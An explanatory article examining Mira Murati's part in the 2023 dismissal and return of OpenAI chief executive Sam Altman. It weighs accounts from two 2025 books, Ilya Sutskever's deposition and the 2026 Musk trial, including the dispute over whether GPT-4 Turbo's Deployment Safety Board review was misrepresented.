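# Mira Murati's part in the 2023 OpenAI crisis, as told in two 2025 books and Ilya Sutskever's deposition

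## What happened at OpenAI in November 2023, and what was Murati's position?

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. On 17 November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and within five days he had his job back. The directors said publicly that he had not been candid with them, but gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, served as interim chief executive for the first two days and worked to bring him back. In 2025 two books and a deposition (sworn pretrial testimony) presented her as the source of much of the evidence that the directors had used against him.

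### The board and the executives

Altman (2023) described OpenAI's structure in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, five months before his dismissal. A nonprofit fully controlled the for-profit subsidiary, and every director owed a duty to the nonprofit's mission of safe and widely beneficial artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. Independent directors held no shares, and Microsoft, which had put billions of dollars into the company, had no board seat. The board could therefore remove a chief executive without asking the investors or the staff. In 2023 Altman, the chief executive, was also a board member.

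OpenAI's board had six members that November. Three worked at the company: Altman; co-founder Greg Brockman, who was president of the company and chairman of the board; and co-founder Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were independent directors. OpenAI (2023) listed them in its announcement of the dismissal as Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The independent directors needed one insider's vote for a majority, and Sutskever joined them.

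Murati was an executive at OpenAI, not a director. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, she worked on AI products at Tesla and Leap Motion, joined OpenAI in 2018, and became senior vice president of research, product and partnerships in 2020 and chief technology officer in 2022. The board's November 2023 announcement said she led the company's research, product and safety functions. That put her in daily contact with Altman, which the independent directors did not have. Asked in the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* how often he had seen one of them, McCauley, at OpenAI's premises, Sutskever answered, "As frequently as board meetings." Directors in that position depend heavily on what executives choose to tell them.

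OpenAI and Microsoft jointly ran the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), a body separate from OpenAI's board of directors, to review new models before release. In an update for the UK AI Safety Summit, dated 26 October 2023, OpenAI (2023) wrote that the DSB "approves decisions by either party to deploy models above a certain capability threshold". It had no say over whether to train a model. Microsoft, in its own paper for the summit, dated the DSB's processes to 2021. It wrote that staff of the two companies prepared files recording how they had identified, measured and managed a model's risks, with results from adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and, where appropriate, from outside evaluators. The DSB then considered the files before the release.

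GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, went through this process. OpenAI called it the first eligible deployment, while Microsoft counted "several frontier models" that had been reviewed. Neither company named the DSB's members in these papers or published the threshold for review, so an outsider could not have told from them whether a revised version of GPT-4 needed a new one. People at OpenAI came to disagree about whether GPT-4 Turbo, announced in November 2023, needed a new review.

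### From dismissal to return

Sutskever and the three independent directors signed the dismissal on Thursday 16 November. Altman spent part of that day at a summit of chief executives in San Francisco. *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman* (O'Brien, 2023), an Associated Press story, reports the account Brockman posted of what followed. At noon on Friday Altman joined a video meeting with every director except Brockman, and Sutskever told him that he was fired. Shortly afterwards Sutskever called Brockman and told him that he too was off the board. The directors meant to keep Brockman as president, but he resigned the same day.

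In their announcement of 17 November, the directors gave one reason for removing Altman, which was that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered them in doing their job. They said they had reached this conclusion through "a deliberative review process". When reporters asked what Altman had not been candid about, OpenAI declined to answer.

In the same announcement, the directors made Murati interim chief executive and said they had "the utmost confidence" in her. Fortune (2023) reported that she then moved to rehire Altman. On 19 November the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch, who held the post until 21 November. More than 700 employees threatened to leave. In his deposition, Sutskever recalled a meeting at which the executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if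 Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with the mission. He remembered Toner replying that it would be consistent. Sutskever soon said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

On 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman, though the formalities took another week. In *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, Altman and Bret Taylor told the staff that Murati would return as chief technology officer and that the board would consist of Taylor as chair, the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and D'Angelo, the only director to stay on. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left. Altman thanked Murati, writing that she "did an amazing job throughout all of this", and did not mention her having any part in his removal.

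### The WilmerHale review

The new board promised an independent review, and on 8 December 2023 a committee of Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to carry it out. The firm's lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and OpenAI executives, and went through more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings on 8 March 2024.

WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between the directors and Altman. It found that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", nor out of worries about the pace of development, the company's finances, or what OpenAI had told investors, customers and business partners. It also found that the directors' public statement of 17 November had accurately recounted their reasons. However, it found that they had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning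 key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry, or giving Altman a chance to respond. This is hard to reconcile with the "deliberative review process" described in the original announcement. Sutskever later agreed under oath that the process "was rushed", and attributed this to the board's inexperience. The firm concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

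Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, read too much into those last words in taking them to mean that the board should not have fired him. A board may have grounds to dismiss someone without being obliged to. Gerut also observed, more convincingly, that the summary left out what had caused the loss of trust. OpenAI kept the full report private (OODA Loop, *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors*, 2024), so outsiders cannot check how the firm weighed what the executives told it, or what Murati said if it interviewed her.

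WilmerHale's finding on product safety is also narrow, since it concerns only why the directors acted. A director who believed that Altman had misled a colleague about a safety review might well have counted that as dishonesty rather than as a worry about the product, and the summary leaves open whether anything like this happened. Toner and McCauley evidently saw the matter as more than a falling-out. Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024) carried a joint statement in which they said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

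### How Murati's role became public

Until March 2024 the public knew Murati as the executive who had become interim chief executive and then helped Altman return. On 7 March, the day before OpenAI released the WilmerHale summary, *The New York Times* reported that she had played a "pivotal role" in his removal. Citing unnamed people, it said she had questioned his management in a private memo to him and had taken her concerns to the board. She rejected the story as an attempt to make her a scapegoat.

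Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, the same month as Jan Leike, with whom he had led the company's work on controlling future, much more capable systems. Fortune (2024) reported Leike's complaint that the company had neglected safety for "shiny products". Murati announced her departure on 25 September 2024, saying she wanted time and space for her own exploration, according to Axios' *CTO Mira Murati leaves OpenAI as other execs depart*. Two senior researchers, Bob McGrew and Barret Zoph, left with her, and Altman wrote that the three had decided independently and amicably.

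Fuller accounts came in 2025. Keach Hagey, a reporter at *The Wall Street Journal*, described the dismissal in that newspaper on 28 March and in *The Optimist*, her biography of Altman, in May. The journalist Karen Hao covered the same events in *Empire of AI*, a history of OpenAI published that month. Sutskever gave his deposition on 1 October 2025, answering questions about, among other things, a 52-page memo on Altman that he had sent to the independent directors. The press was discussing the deposition by 2 November, when *Ilya’s 10-Hour Deposition in Musk v. OpenAI Lawsuit Reveals Explosive New Details* (Sun, 2025) called it the closest anyone had come to the truth about the affair.

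### The Musk lawsuit

Sutskever testified because Elon Musk had sued OpenAI over a separate matter. Musk co-founded OpenAI, gave it $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018. He sued in March 2024 and, as SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026) recounts, filed again in federal court a few months later. He alleged that Altman, Brockman and the company had abandoned the nonprofit purpose for which he had given the money, and that Microsoft had helped them.

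In an American civil suit, each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath before trial. During Sutskever's deposition, the lawyers disagreed about how far this power extended to the events of November 2023. His own lawyer objected that the board's procedures had nothing to do with Musk's claims, and that the court had allowed questions about the dismissal only. OpenAI's lawyer replied that the magistrate judge had ruled the matters of November 2023 relevant, and carried on. Before the trial, the court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence, and TechYes lists Murati, Altman, Sutskever, Brockman, Toner and McCauley among those whose depositions became partly public. Private messages also became public, including texts between Altman and Murati from the days of the crisis, which Fortune (2026) described as the source of countless internet jokes.

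The trial opened in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026. Jurors watched Murati's testimony on video. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reported that Musk's lawyers cited her, Sutskever and Toner while cross-examining Altman, to persuade the jury that he could not be trusted. Altman replied that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) gives the statute of limitations as three years. Schrager's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* reports OpenAI's argument that time had run out because Musk's direct donations stopped in 2017 and the for-profit company dated from 2019. The jury's finding was advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez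 Rogers, adopted it and dismissed the claims (The Washington Times, 2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

The jurors had to decide the deadline question first, and once they had answered it they had no reason to go further. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* lists questions they left undecided, including whether Microsoft had aided a breach of trust and whether Musk's attempts to hire away OpenAI staff counted against him. They did not have to decide whether Murati's account of Altman was true. Even a verdict on the merits would not have required that, because Musk's two claims were that OpenAI and its co-founders had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves. Her testimony was relevant to those claims mainly because it could affect whether jurors believed Altman.

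## What do the 2025 books and Sutskever's deposition say Murati documented?

Murati supplied most of the screenshots in the case that Sutskever wrote against Altman. Hagey and Sutskever describe her passing on messages and complaints in 2023, and Hao quotes her doubting that Altman should lead the company. A list of complaints that she wrote in September 2022, apparently for Altman himself, became public at the Musk trial.

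### Hagey's account

Hagey's excerpt in *The Wall Street Journal* drew on dozens of interviews with insiders. According to Al-Sibai's retelling of the excerpt in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*, Sutskever, who had rarely dealt with Toner before autumn 2023, called her and suggested that she talk to Murati, without explaining what worried him. Murati then told Toner a series of stories about what she considered Altman's toxic management style. Sutskever told Toner that he had similar concerns only after she had heard Murati's stories.

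One of Murati's complaints was about Brockman, who chaired the board but reported to her. According to thezvi's blog post *OpenAI #12*, she told the directors that whenever she and Brockman disagreed, he went around her to Altman. The Decoder's *Peter Thiel reportedly warned Sam Altman about AI safety conflicts* links this complaint to the directors' decision to remove Brockman from the board too. If so, the directors relied on Murati in acting against both Altman and Brockman.

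She also told Toner that when she raised problems with Altman, he brought the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings for weeks. The summaries of Hagey's excerpt differ on how this ended. Al-Sibai writes that Altman insisted on it until Murati promised not to share certain information with the board, whereas The Decoder writes only that she decided not to share her concerns. The difference matters because managers often bring in human resources when they fall out with a subordinate, and this can be innocent. Pressing an executive to keep something from the directors would be serious, and close to what they accused Altman of when they dismissed him.

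In thezvi's summary, Sutskever collected dozens of examples of alleged lies and other bad behaviour, backed largely by screenshots from Murati's Slack account. The example the press has repeated most often concerns legal advice about the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo. Other summaries give Murati a larger part in compiling the evidence. The Decoder reports that she and Sutskever gathered it together for months, *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a DeepLearning.AI article, adds Toner as a third documenter, and Al-Sibai writes that both Murati and Sutskever sent PDF files to the directors. Sutskever testified under oath that he wrote and sent the memo and that Murati supplied him with material. His account is the better evidence on this point because he was describing his own actions.

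Hagey also suggests why the board said so little after the dismissal. The directors had got much of their information from Murati and were counting on her support, and they felt they could not give examples without exposing her. So they published one vague sentence about candour, which gave staff loyal to Altman no specific reason to reconsider. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Murati then joined the other executives in threatening to quit unless the directors explained the dismissal or resigned within 30 minutes. The directors could hardly answer in front of the executives without revealing that some of their evidence had come from Murati.

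thezvi points out that protecting a source, though a reason to say little in public, does not explain why the directors asked Murati to become interim chief executive without telling her privately why they had fired Altman. They did tell her within days. Field's *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* reports that in the early hours of Monday 20 November she texted Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons". By then they were already replacing her with Shear.

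### Hao's account

Hagey had access to Altman and many of the people around him, while OpenAI kept Hao at arm's length, according to *OpenAI’s Sam ALtman is a visionary with a trustworthiness problem*, The Economist's review of both books. Hao relied instead on many individuals. She interviewed more than 90 current and former employees, including executives, according to Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* *The Atlantic* published an adaptation of Hao's book in May 2025.

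That article quotes Murati as saying in 2023 that she did not feel "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, writes that she said this to staffers. Hao reports a similar remark by Sutskever, that Altman should not "have the finger on the button for AGI", and according to Slashdot's extract, Sutskever said it to three board members. It would be useful to know for certain who heard Murati's remark, because it amounts to advice to remove Altman if she made it to directors who were weighing his future, but the directors may never have heard it if she made it to colleagues. Murati's remark also goes further than the complaints in Hagey's account, which are about how Altman ran the company and treated her.

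Hetzner and Ivanova (2025), in *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*, write that Hao's book "pins much of the responsibility" for the dismissal on Sutskever and Murati together. By their account, both worried about Altman's alleged fixation on paying the bills to the detriment of transparency. In their summary, the two also share the blame for the dismissal's failure because they moved too slowly and did not win over other key executives. In Hao's telling, however, the directors did not rely only on the pair's complaints. Slashdot quotes her as writing that the directors had already found that Altman "had not been forthcoming with them about a range of issues".

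### How Sutskever put the memo together

The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* gives the most detailed account of what Murati handed over. Sutskever recalls discussing Altman with the independent directors. One of them, most likely D'Angelo, then asked whether he had screenshots, and he responded with the 52-page memo. He testified that "most or all" of the screenshots in it came from Murati. On its first page he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", and of undermining his executives and setting them against each other. He thought the board should fire Altman, and he sent the memo only to the independent directors, as a disappearing email. Sutskever said that if Altman had learned of the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear".

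Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, then went through parts of the memo and asked Sutskever where each had come from. The memo accused OpenAI's chief executive of lying, so she had good reason to pick its weakest parts. Even so, the answers are Sutskever's own, and they show how much he took on trust.

Some of what Murati told Sutskever had happened to her. Under the heading "Pitting People Against Each Other", he gave the example "Daniela versus Mira", which he had heard about from Murati. Daniela was Daniela Amodei, OpenAI's former vice-president of safety and policy. She had left OpenAI in 2020, so the quarrel was about three years old by autumn 2023. Sutskever described no attempt to get Amodei's side.

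Another section was titled "Subtle Retaliation in Response to Mira's Feedback". It included a screenshot of Murati's written review of Altman, which she had supplied, and discussed meetings between the two that Diane Yoon attended. Yoon led human resources at OpenAI, so these are probably the meetings that Hagey describes. Both Murati and Yoon could speak to what happened there, but Sutskever did not ask Yoon.

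Murati had less direct knowledge of Altman's departure from Y Combinator, the start-up investment firm he ran before OpenAI. Sutskever wrote that the firm had pushed Altman out because he "was creating chaos, starting lots of new projects, pitting people against each other". He heard this from Murati, who was relating a conversation with Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, so the story had passed through at least three people before the directors read it. Sutskever did not check it with Lightcap.

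Sutskever's claim that Altman was pushed out of Y Combinator may still be partly true. The Economist, drawing on the two books, writes that the firm's co-founders grew frustrated with Altman for moonlighting at OpenAI and that one of them, Jessica Livingston, fired him. Altman denies that anyone fired him. If the books are right, Sutskever was right that Altman was pushed out, but the main reason was Altman's divided attention. Sutskever gave a different reason in his memo, one that happened to resemble Murati's own complaints about OpenAI.

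Sutskever's claim about Brockman has even less support. He wrote that Brockman had been "essentially fired" from the payments company Stripe, and when Eddy asked for the basis, he replied, "Mira told me." Murati had come to OpenAI from other companies, so she was presumably repeating something she had heard, but the testimony does not identify her source. Sutskever served on the board with Brockman and could have asked him, but testified that it had not occurred to him. Without more support, the claim is best treated as a rumour.

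The memo also reproduced text messages between Altman and Brockman. Sutskever at first could not remember how he had obtained them, but when Eddy suggested they came from Murati, he said he thought that was right. He did not explain how she got them. Screenshots are still better evidence than a retold conversation because a reader can judge the words directly, although whoever chooses the images can leave out the messages before and after.

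Some of the memo drew on Sutskever's own experience rather than on Murati. He wrote that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, a senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. He also faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting demands by Dario Amodei, Daniela's brother, who had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. The Pachocki episode shows that by lying Sutskever could mean telling two people incompatible things. Hagey is more forgiving of such behaviour, and The Economist notes that she attributes some of it to Altman's dislike of conflict. Two people could accept the same facts about the Pachocki episode and still disagree about whether Altman had lied.

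### What Sutskever said about secondhand knowledge

Sutskever explained why he had checked so little: "I fully believed the information that Mira was giving me." The memo referred the directors to other people, including the researchers Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, and named Peter Welinder, another OpenAI employee, as a witness. Sutskever did not know whether anyone had followed up the suggestions about McGrew and Ryder. As far as he knew, no director had spoken to Welinder about these matters.

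When Eddy turned to the safety review, Sutskever said he had believed at the time that he knew Altman's position, but had known it only secondhand. He told her that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". Eddy asked whether he had learned facts that changed his view, and he said no. He added that secondhand knowledge could be very useful, but that it was "an invitation for further investigation". He regretted the lack of investigation, but did not say that Murati had misled him.

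Sutskever thought it "possible and likely" that he had shown Murati the finished memo, but had no definite memory of it. He said that he had shown it to nobody else at OpenAI before sending it to the directors. If Murati read it, she could have corrected anything he had misunderstood, including the stories about Y Combinator and Stripe. Otherwise, she may not have known that he was presenting those stories to the directors as grounds for removing Altman.

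Eddy also read Sutskever two passages from Hagey's article. He confirmed that he had been waiting for a board that would allow Altman to be replaced, meaning one with a majority "not obviously friendly with Sam". He had been considering replacing Altman for at least a year. He corrected her statement that he had expected employees to cheer at the dismissal, saying he had expected them not to feel strongly either way. He also said that he had not spoken to Hagey for the article and did not know who had. Hagey therefore relied on other people for her description of his state of mind, and she got one point right and overstated the other. That is a fair record, but it is a reason for some caution about the private thoughts and conversations elsewhere in her account.

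### Fifty-two pages or seventy

In 2026 *The New Yorker* described a larger set of papers. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, the magazine said that Sutskever compiled roughly 70 pages of memos about Altman and Brockman, using Slack messages and human resources documents. The 52 pages in the deposition are the Altman memo alone. Sutskever testified that he had written a similar memo criticising Brockman and sent it to the board too. Musk's lawyers did not have that memo, and they argued with Sutskever's lawyer over whether they had ever asked for it.

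A Brockman memo of about 18 pages would account for the difference in page counts, so *The New Yorker* and Sutskever do not necessarily contradict each other. This is only an inference from the page counts, and the magazine may have counted attachments differently. A Brockman memo would also explain why The Decoder mentions two long documents by Sutskever, though it describes both as being about Altman.

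### What Murati had told Altman in 2022

The 2022 feedback document is the best evidence that Murati's complaints predated any plan to remove Altman that involved her. It is dated 30 September, two months before the release of ChatGPT, and she apparently shared it with Altman directly. According to Field, who reported on it as a trial exhibit, Murati wrote that "constant panic around our projects, people, goals, etc generates chaos and churn". She complained that OpenAI talked about focus but tried to do everything fast, because Altman kept changing priorities and moving people between projects.

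She also objected to how he handled disagreements. He and the executive team differed over the importance of the applied AI team, and she asked him to bring his concerns to her: "I don't want to find out from others". She wrote that going elsewhere undermined the company's leadership. She also wrote that he would tell her a person or team was failing, but also that he did not know what was going on and might be wrong. She proposed that he come to her for information and set up detailed reviews until he understood. She wrote that the company's most-cited goal was $100 million in revenue, and that in Altman's view "it didn't matter how we got to this number".

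Much of this reappears in the 2023 accounts. Murati's complaint that Altman discussed his concerns with others resembles her later complaint that Brockman took disagreements to Altman behind her back, and the "chaos" of 2022 recurs in the story about Y Combinator. Either Altman behaved the same way at both organisations, or Murati's experience at OpenAI affected how she retold what Lightcap had said. The passages Field quotes describe a chief executive who was disorganised and bypassed Murati. They do not accuse Altman of lying or of evading a safety review, and the charge of dishonesty is prominent only in the 2023 material.

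This may be the document that Sutskever copied into his memo. He described what he copied as Murati's review of Altman, but he gave no date for it in his testimony.

### How far the accounts depend on Murati

Hagey, Hao and Sutskever agree that Murati had serious doubts about Altman, and the 2022 document proves she had some of them. Their agreement is much weaker evidence that Altman did what she said he did. Sutskever learned about the human resources meetings, the advice on the safety review and the quarrel with Daniela Amodei from Murati. The directors also heard from her, and then received Sutskever's memo, which drew much of its material from her. Because both accounts of these episodes came from Murati, a director who found that the memo matched what she had said on the telephone might have wrongly thought that two executives were confirming each other.

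The same problem applies to the books. thezvi infers from the content and timing of Hagey's article that Murati was presumably one of its sources, but says he knows nothing nonpublic about it. This is reasonable, but only a guess. Toner had been on the call with Murati, three directors had received the memo, and any of them, or someone they had confided in, could have described its contents. Murati is the original witness whether Hagey heard the story from her or from a director she had told. Hao's 90 interviewees don't solve the problem either, because very few people can have been present when Altman and Murati met one to one.

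The *New York Times* reported in March 2024 that Murati had approached the board in the weeks before the dismissal (Isaac, 2024). The story was therefore circulating a year before the books, and neither author invented it. The report is further evidence that she complained, but it doesn't show that her complaints were accurate.

Other parts of the case against Altman did not depend on Murati's account. In the summer of 2023, a director learned by chance of a problem with the OpenAI Startup Fund, and the board later discovered that Altman personally owned it, though he said he did not benefit from it. In Hagey's account, Altman also told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner off the board, which McCauley had not said. Sutskever had wanted Altman gone for at least a year, as he repeated at the trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With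 Musk*. Toner likewise testified, according to Field, that what Murati and Sutskever told the directors had materially advanced concerns they already held.

Dario and Daniela Amodei, who left OpenAI long before the crisis, made similar complaints. Nolan notes that in Hao's book they call Altman's tactics "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse". They went on to run Anthropic, a competitor, which is a reason to discount their view somewhat. According to The Economist, colleagues at Loopt, Altman's first company, twice tried to persuade its board to dismiss him. These complaints make Murati's description of him more believable, but they don't confirm what he said to her in a particular meeting in 2023.

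Testing these claims would require asking the other people who were there. Yoon could describe the meetings with human resources, Lightcap could say what he had told Murati about Y Combinator, and Brockman could respond to the claim about Stripe. The claim about the safety review is the easiest to test because it depends on whether one named lawyer, Jason Kwon, gave the advice that Altman attributed to him.

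## What happened over the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo?

By Murati's account, Altman told her in 2023 that OpenAI's legal department saw no need for GPT-4 Turbo to go to the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), the joint OpenAI and Microsoft body that reviewed new models. She asked Jason Kwon, the senior lawyer, who told her something different, so she had the model reviewed. There is fairly good evidence that Altman misstated Kwon's opinion, but not that he did so on purpose. Murati has testified that the review took place, though it remains unclear whether the rules required one. People who retell the story often confuse these three questions.

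### Where the story comes from

Hagey told the story in an article in March 2025. According to thezvi's summary, Altman told Murati that the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo didn't need to go through the DSB, but the head lawyer denied telling Altman this. thezvi assumed that OpenAI then released the model without going to the DSB.

Sutskever had already covered the episode in a section of his 2023 memo headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". According to the memo, Altman cited Kwon by name. When Murati asked Kwon about this on Slack, he replied, "ugh . . . confused where sam got that impression." The screenshots in the section presumably show this exchange. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, all of them came from Murati.

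The transcript includes the section's heading and the lawyers' questions about it, but not the images. The memo is also not among the exhibits released on 29 and 30 April 2026, the first two batches described in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). Those exhibits are mostly emails and texts between Musk and OpenAI's other founders.

The jury watched Murati's own account on video on 6 May 2026. Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, reports that a lawyer asked her whether, as she understood it, Altman had been telling the truth about the legal department. She answered, "No." She testified that after speaking to Altman she checked with Kwon and confirmed that what the two men were saying was "not the same thing", which she called "misalignment". She said she made sure the model went through the DSB, to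 be safe. Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury*, describes the same answer but takes it from The Verge, which published Peters's report, so the two articles count as one source for what she said.

Peters does not name the model. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* credits *The New Yorker* with identifying it as GPT-4 Turbo. This is almost certainly right, because Sutskever's memo and Murati's testimony both concern Altman, Kwon and the DSB. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy also called that section of the memo "the Turbo matter" when she questioned Sutskever about it.

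### Whether the model needed a review

Without a published threshold for review, one could reasonably have argued either that the DSB's earlier approval of GPT-4 covered GPT-4 Turbo or that the changes were large enough to need a new review. thezvi believes that Altman deserved to be fired, yet he wrote that bypassing the DSB in this case "was not crazy". He objected instead to lying about the lawyer's opinion.

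Kwon was puzzled that Altman thought Kwon had cleared the model to go without a review, but this does not mean Kwon thought a review was necessary. He may not have considered the question until Murati asked him. Murati's decision to send the model for review doesn't show that it was necessary either. She oversaw product and safety, so her judgement carries some weight, but an executive might send a model for review "to be safe" because she is unsure of the rule.

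The DSB's working methods may also have left room for doubt. According to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026), Toner compared making AI models to alchemy in her video testimony and said there was no clear-cut way to test them for safety, though the methods of OpenAI's safety board had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time. If the reviews were still fairly improvised in 2023, the rule about which models needed one may have been too, and Altman could have sincerely believed that GPT-4 Turbo was exempt. He would still have had no grounds for attributing that belief to Kwon unless Kwon had said something like it.

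### Whether OpenAI skipped the review

The day after the jury watched Murati's testimony, Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, contradicted it while questioning David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's team had hired as an expert on nonprofit governance. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Molo contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe.

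Schizer was giving his opinion on facts that Molo asked him to assume, so his answer is not evidence that OpenAI skipped the review. If Molo meant the DSB's review, his assumption conflicts with what Murati had told the same jury. Molo's case against Altman did not need the claim about the release. He could still have accused Altman of giving the executive in charge of safety a false reason not to hold a review, and Schizer would probably have objected to that too.

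Murati had some reason to say that the model was reviewed, because she would have shared the blame for skipping the DSB. But she would have been foolish to invent a review, because OpenAI and Microsoft, both defendants in the lawsuit, ran the DSB together and could each have checked her claim against their own records. Her testimony is probably true, although Peters, in reporting it, does not say when the DSB considered the model or what it decided.

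When Eddy asked Sutskever whether GPT-4 Turbo "actually went through the DSB", Sutskever said he did not know. He had therefore told the directors about the episode without knowing how it ended. A director who read the section without asking Murati about it could easily have assumed, as thezvi later did, that OpenAI had released the model without a safety review.

### Whether Altman misstated Kwon's opinion

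Kwon's Slack message is the strongest evidence in the episode because he wrote it to a colleague at the time, before any lawsuit gave people a reason to slant their accounts. Someone could have left out the surrounding messages, but it is hard to think of a context in which a lawyer who had told Altman that no review was needed would write that he was confused about where Altman got that impression.

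The evidence of what Altman said is weaker. Peters writes that Murati checked with Kwon after "speaking with" Altman, which suggests a conversation. If so, his words are known only through her. According to the memo, he cited Kwon, but in Murati's testimony, as Peters reports it, he cited the legal department. If he named only the department, he might have been relying on another lawyer, and Kwon's denial would not show that he was wrong.

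Eddy asked Sutskever whether he was sure that Kwon was general counsel at the time, and Sutskever could not remember Kwon's title. Peters writes that Kwon joined in 2021 as general counsel and is now chief strategy officer, but does not say when he changed jobs. If he changed jobs before the episode, someone else may have been speaking for the legal department.

Altman and Kwon may also have misunderstood each other. Eddy asked whether Kwon had in fact been "disturbed by his discussions with Sam about this", so the memo evidently said that the two had talked about the review and that Kwon was unhappy about it. Kwon might have said, for instance, that a minor update would not normally need to go to the DSB, and Altman might have taken this as clearance for GPT-4 Turbo. Kwon's word "impression" fits such a mix-up, but it would also be a tactful word for a lawyer who suspected his chief executive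 of lying. Sutskever heard from Murati that Kwon was disturbed and never spoke to Kwon about the matter, so the memo is little help in choosing between these readings.

Sutskever admitted that he had not really known whether Altman opposed a review. Altman could have told Murati that GPT-4 Turbo did not need to go to the DSB and still have been content for her to send it. Passing off his own view as a lawyer's would still have been dishonest, but less serious than trying to keep a model away from its reviewers.

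Murati described the same behaviour on other occasions, which makes an innocent explanation less likely. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her concern about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". But her description of a habit can't confirm her account of one conversation, since both come from her. Toner's discovery about GPT-4, described below, is more useful because Toner made it herself.

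Altman probably told Murati something untrue about the lawyers' opinion. Whether he knew it was untrue depends on what Kwon had told him beforehand, and neither Murati nor Sutskever has described hearing that conversation. Molo was less careful in his closing argument. CP24's *Musk, OpenAI lawyers begin closing arguments in landmark trial* (2026) quotes him telling the jurors that five witnesses had called Altman "a liar under oath". Murati was one of the five, but her reported answer about the legal department was narrower. She said that, as she understood it, Altman had not been telling the truth, and she could have said the same if he had carelessly repeated something false.

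### What Altman and OpenAI have said

A representative of OpenAI, where Kwon is still an executive, said the matter was "not a big deal". This addresses the episode's importance but does not dispute Murati's account of it. If the DSB did review the model, the comment is fair as regards the danger to the public. It is much less convincing as an answer to the directors, who accused Altman of a lack of candour.

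Altman testified on 12 May. The Mendocino Voice reports that Molo listed Murati, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had sworn that Altman lied to, misled or deceived them, and asked whether he agreed. Altman said he was not aware of what they had said, but did not agree. When Molo said that people Altman had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, he answered, "I have heard people say that," according to Bloomberg Government. He would not concede that the directors had fired him for lying, and blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust.

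Miscommunication could explain what happened with Kwon, but Altman was talking about his dismissal as a whole. None of these answers covers what he told Murati about GPT-4 Turbo or where he got it. According to Tech Brew's *Altman’s day in court*, his lawyers later filed a brief objecting to the accusations Molo had aired during the cross-examination.

### The GPT-4 features and the test in India

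Two earlier complaints about safety reviews are easy to confuse with this one. Both concern what Altman told the directors and date from about a year earlier, when OpenAI was preparing the original GPT-4.

At a board meeting in December 2022, Altman said that the safety reviewers had approved several features of GPT-4 (three, according to thezvi, following Hagey). Toner asked for the paperwork and found that they had approved only one. The unapproved features included one that let customers fine-tune the model, meaning train it further for their own purposes, and one that used it as a personal assistant. Toner found the error from documents, without relying on Murati or Kwon. Altman may have been careless about what the reviewers had cleared, but he made the same kind of mistake that Murati later described, and in the same direction. That makes it harder to attribute the GPT-4 Turbo episode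 to one confused conversation with a lawyer.

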